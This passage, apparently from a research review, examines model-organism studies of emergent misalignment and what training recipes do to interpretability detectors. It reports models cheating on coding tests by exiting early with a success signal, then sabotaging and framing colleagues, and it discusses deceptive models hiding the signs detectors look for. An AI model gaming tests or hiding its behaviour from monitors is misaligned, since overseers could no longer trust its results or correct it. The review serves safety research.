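Anthropic came close to doing this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding tasks from Anthropic's real model training. The models learned to cheat on the tests, for instance by exiting the program with a success signal before the tests could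 run. They then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Training rewarded passing the tests, so the sabotage was a side effect. This is much closer to how developers fear misalignment will arise than training a model on examples of sabotage.

Part of the process was still artificial. The tasks had known weaknesses, and the researchers told the models about the cheats beforehand, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents describing the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting its models to discover the cheats without this help. The study therefore belongs somewhere between the second and third steps on the 2023 scale. Golechha and colleagues defend the study by arguing that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's ordinary training data, and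 may already have done so.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models. All four learned to cheat under most of the settings when the prompt described the cheats, and two did when only the invented documents described them. The broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the runs that had learned to cheat from the documents, average misalignment scores ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent, and much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In one run the model did so 65 percent of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of a standard set of general questions.

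They also found that in two of the four models, the invented documents alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. So in those two models, the invented documents account for some of the misbehaviour that one might otherwise attribute to reward hacking.

Yudelson and Ivanov left the documents out. Their two models discovered a wide range of cheats for themselves and used some of them on unfamiliar tasks, but scored about zero on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples. Perhaps the documents lead a model to associate reward hacking with bad AIs, so that learning to hack changes its character more widely. But both earlier studies found some broad misbehaviour in models that had read about the cheats only in a prompt, though the prompt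 may have had a similar effect. Yudelson and Ivanov also allow that their training may have been too short or badly tuned. A commenter on their post added that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment from reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

One of Anthropic's remedies was equally hard to reproduce in another model. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as disobedient when it cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov list it among three measures that worked in Anthropic's study. Golechha and colleagues tried it on a small model and found no such clear benefit. On two of their tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts.

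The Anthropic study supports the claim that learning to cheat on realistic coding tasks can make a language model misbehave much more widely, at least when the model has been told about the cheats. It does not support a forecast that the next commercial model will turn out this way. In the causal chain, tasks that allow cheating lead a model to learn to cheat, and learning to cheat leads to broad misbehaviour. A developer can watch for cheating in its own training runs, much as researchers could test the mosquitoes in B. But if models can hide the broad misbehaviour, the developer has to rely on model organisms for the link from cheating to misbehaviour, and the three studies' findings conflict on that link.

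## How to check an organism for differences that matter

Developers who have to rely on a model organism can still look for the differences most likely to mislead them, as comparative process tracing recommends. The first thing to check is the training that produced the organism, because experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that it can distort results in several ways. Most of these experiments tested interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what is happening inside a model, so they are most relevant to claims that a detector works.

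### How far mechanisms recur across models

A reviewer first needs some reason to expect two language models to work alike inside. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for evidence in a very simple mechanism, attention heads that attend mainly to the token immediately before. Attention heads are components that let a language model draw on earlier tokens (words or parts of words) when it predicts the next one. Trott followed these heads through the training of 36 small models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The models came in four sizes, with nine versions of each that differed only in their random seed, which fixes such things as the starting weights.

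In all four sizes, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. But in the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

Two models can therefore have "the same" mechanism in one respect but not another. Trott lists five respects: components may do the same job, sit in the same position, develop at the same time, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to the same geometric pattern in the model's weights or activations (its internal numerical states as it processes text). A tool that looked for this head only in layer 3 would miss it in some models that have it.

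This gives some support for assuming that language models share basic mechanisms, but much weaker support for assuming that they share the mechanisms behind misbehaviour. All these models learned to predict the next token, and attending to the previous one helps with that, so we would expect the heads to recur. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions.

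### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually make an organism by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model (the base model) further on a narrow set of examples. This can leave a mark that a naturally misaligned model would lack. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in 33 organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms included models trained to repeat false facts, give harmful advice or hide a secret word.

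Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its base model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the base model's activations from the organism's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position over all the texts. They translated these averages into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the average difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

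An AI agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the organisms when it saw these results and could ask the models five questions. An agent that could ask fifty questions but did not see the activation differences identified it for 39 percent. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the organisms had overfitted. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of each organism's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the base model's values. The organisms became worse at predicting their own training examples, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

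A white-box method, which examines a model's activations or weights and not only its outputs, could therefore pass a test on these organisms just by detecting the mark. That would be an intervention disanalogy of the kind LaFollette and Shanks described in animals. A reviewer who has the base model can run the same comparison on any organism. If the comparison reveals the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text, the organism is probably too easy a test.

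### Changing the training recipe

An organism with no obvious mark may still give a result specific to its recipe. To test how much the recipe matters, Szablewski and colleagues made 61 organisms from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

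Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned a finished model, using example conversations, invented documents that express the quirk, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three more did the same but mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh built the quirk into normal post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For this, they reran OLMo's DPO stage with the quirk worked into less than 2.5 percent of the data, to approximate what would happen if the original data had happened to favour the quirk.

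A tool might do better on one organism than another because the first shows its quirk more often, such as mentioning submarines. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They measured how often the quirk appeared in answers to 435 prompts about the relevant subject, using another AI model as the judge. Among the OLMo cake organisms, the rates ran from 23 to 31 percent. They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared on other subjects, and excluded from the main analysis a few organisms whose quirk an investigator could guess from ordinary outputs.

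The tools still gave very different results. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second AI model tried to name the quirk from these descriptions, without being told what to look for. Its accuracy averaged 41.1 percent for the organisms trained directly and 10.8 percent for those whose quirk was part of normal post-training.

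Distillation, in which a new model (the student) is trained on the answers of an existing organism (the teacher), also made quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students, always from a different base model than the teacher's, and the oracle's accuracy on them averaged 16.3 percent. Accuracy was lowest, about 5 to 6 percent, for students whose teachers were trained with DPO. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, while students are trained only on the teacher's more ordinary answers.

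No simple ranking of recipes held up, because the order often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Training on new data, generated by another method, also made the submarine quirk harder to find, although the organisms showed it about as often as before. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation. However, shuffling was tested only on the cake organisms, whose quirk was hard to find anyway.

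A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a detector's success on organisms that were all made the same way, even if their quirks differ.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Xilin Wang, David Bau and Byron Wallace propose checking three things:

- **Behaviour.** The organism shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
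- **Ability.** It still does about as well as its base model on tests of knowledge and conversation.
- **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning is hard to tell from the base model's, and its activations do not give away the purpose of the fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 existing organisms, each trained to follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. On the conversation test, the organisms' scores were 86 percent of their base model's. An AI judge shown reasoning from an organism and from the base model could tell which was which about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then retrained all 80 organisms with DPO to follow the same rules just as accurately. The judge's success rate fell to about 55 percent, and the organisms recovered much of their lost ability.

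Retraining also changed what one interpretability tool, the logit lens, could find. The logit lens converts activations from a layer partway through a model into words as if they came from the last layer. Across the 80 pairs, changes in the ability and naturalness scores explained 25 percent of the variation in how much the logit lens improved at recovering the hidden rule, beyond what the rule's depth explained. It tended to improve most on the organisms that regained the most ability. Only one of the other eight methods tested showed a significant relationship, and it was less robust.

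Among the original organisms, the more able ones had rules that were easier to recover, even for an investigator who saw only ten of the organism's answers and none of its internals. This is probably because simple rules are easier to guess and do less damage to a model that learns them. Comparing each organism with its own retrained version removes this confound, because both have the same rule.

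Wang and colleagues also suggest repairing an organism by merging it with its base model:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

Here W is the model's weights, and q, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 after fine-tuning, then at q = 0.8 the merged weight is 0.58. They tried this on a medical model trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8 it still gave the biased answer about three-quarters of the time, as it had before merging. As q fell, its medical accuracy rose from 82 percent of the base model's towards 97 percent, but at q = 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to count as installed.

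The studies disagree about another remedy, mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues recommend it because even one unrelated text for every ten training examples made the traces much fainter, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs they were trying to implant. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of OLMo organisms and found that mixing made the oracle less accurate in two, more accurate in two and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six of their comparisons it made the organism's reasoning less natural, partly because the organisms picked up the style of the added conversations. The organisms wrote their reasoning as a bulleted list about 11 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the base model. Part of the disagreement may come from the data,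 since Minder and colleagues mixed in general web text and Wang and colleagues mixed in conversations. Either way, mixing in other data is not evidence that an organism is realistic.

### Two meanings of "realistic"

Szablewski and colleagues found that their more realistic organisms were often harder to interpret, while Wang and colleagues found that organisms closer to the base model were often easier to interpret. The two groups mean different things by "realistic", so these findings don't contradict each other. Szablewski and colleagues count an organism as realistic if it acquired its quirk in the way a real model might, while Wang and colleagues count it as realistic if it otherwise resembles its base model, however it acquired the behaviour.

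The definitions do not fully explain the conflict, because an organism can be realistic in both senses. For example, among the 19 OLMo organisms that Wang and colleagues retested, the one with submarines built into normal post-training did better on general knowledge than the other submarine organisms. The two papers differ more in what they measured. Szablewski and colleagues mostly applied their tools to the difference between an organism and its base model. Wang and colleagues found strong correlations in these 19 organisms, such as 0.76 between general knowledge and success with the logit lens, when they read the organism's activations alone. When they used the difference from the base model, that correlation fell to 0.16, which is not significant.

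Detailed results from Szablewski and colleagues show the reversal within a single quirk. The figures are the average probability that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related words, at whichever of three layers gave the highest value.

| How the organism acquired the quirk | Difference from base model | Organism alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal post-training | 0.034 | 0.0008 |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 0.208 | 0.0005 |
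| Example conversations afterwards, unmixed | 0.687 | 0.0002 |

The organism with the most realistic history was the hardest to read by one measure and the easiest by the other. But the numbers in the last column are tiny, and Szablewski and colleagues estimate that they are no higher than noise. If the base model also produces a few such words, an organism could score well in that column just by staying close to the base model. The correlation of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence that intact organisms reveal more about their quirks.

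The car-buying organisms provide better evidence, because the logit lens helped an investigator predict their decisions. The lens was applied while the model was answering questions about cars, whereas Szablewski and colleagues mostly looked for quirks in text on other subjects. Both findings could be right. Artificial training may leave traces in unrelated text, and damage may make the model's reasoning harder to follow when it is exhibiting the behaviour.

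Intact organisms can be easier or harder to read. Wang and colleagues made 163 medical organisms with biases about patients' race, sex or age. A tool similar to the logit lens detected more about a racial bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a sex bias in organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40). A researcher who wants a worst-case organism therefore has to show that it is the worst case for the particular tool and behaviour.

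### A shared cause that was not shared

Organisms would be much easier to compare if they all misbehaved through the same internal cause, and emergent misalignment seemed to offer one. Anna Soligo and colleagues had earlier studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on different kinds of bad advice. They compared the models' activations and extracted from each model a "misalignment direction", a pattern that researchers could add to produce misbehaviour or remove to reduce it. The directions from different models were very similar. If all emergent misalignment had to pass through this direction, it would be a bottleneck, and researchers could compare source and target there without tracing how each had become misaligned.

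*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the similarity held for a wider range of training data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3.1, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

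They then removed the directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code organism raised it to 15.28 percent. A developer who derived this remedy from the insecure-code organism and applied it to the medical-advice model would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

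This failed as a bottleneck comparison. The direction affects misbehaviour within the medical organism, but the two organisms do not share it, even though they came from the same base model and both had emergent misalignment. The earlier agreement probably reflected how similar the training sets were, since they all consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. If researchers plan to make organisms by many routes and trust what they have in common, the routes have to differ in ways that matter. However, the removal test covered only one pair of organisms, and there may be a real bottleneck somewhere else.

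Li and colleagues found a pattern that held more widely. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the planned training data in the base model's activations. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. A developer could take this measurement on its own model in advance, which would give it the sort of partial knowledge of the target that Steel's procedure needs. The measurement would help predict which prompts will draw harmful answers if the training causes any, but not whether the training will cause them. Li and colleagues tested only training on fixed examples, so the pattern may not hold for the reinforcement learning in the reward-hacking studies.

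The pattern also distinguishes trained organisms from prompted ones. When Li and colleagues made models misbehave by instructing them to be evil or showing them examples of evil answers, closer prompts did not consistently produce worse behaviour. A model prompted to misbehave may therefore be a poor guide to one that learned to misbehave in training.

### No naturally misaligned model to compare

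The studies of training recipes compared organisms with one another or with a base model, but none compared an organism with a model that had become misaligned without anyone intending it. Minder and colleagues came closest when they examined models that had gone through ordinary chat training, but those models were not misaligned.

The results refute simple induction for interpretability tools, because changing the recipe can change the result even when the behaviour is the same and equally frequent. But such comparisons cannot show that an organism is a good model of its target. Suppose an organism carries no readable trace, gives the same result under all seven recipes and matches its base model on every test of ability. A commercial model that became deceptive during reinforcement learning might still deceive by a process that none of the seven recipes produces. That training might also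 have made the commercial model's reasoning strange, in which case making the organism more like its base model would make it less like the commercial model.

Most of the organisms were also small and their behaviours harmless. Szablewski and colleagues think that models of 1 billion parameters are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, and Wang and colleagues' largest organisms had 8 billion. A deceptive model might hide the signs that a detector looks for, which a model trained to prefer Italian food has no reason to do. Even the most realistic training recipe changed only one stage of post-training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks acquired earlier would be harder to detect.
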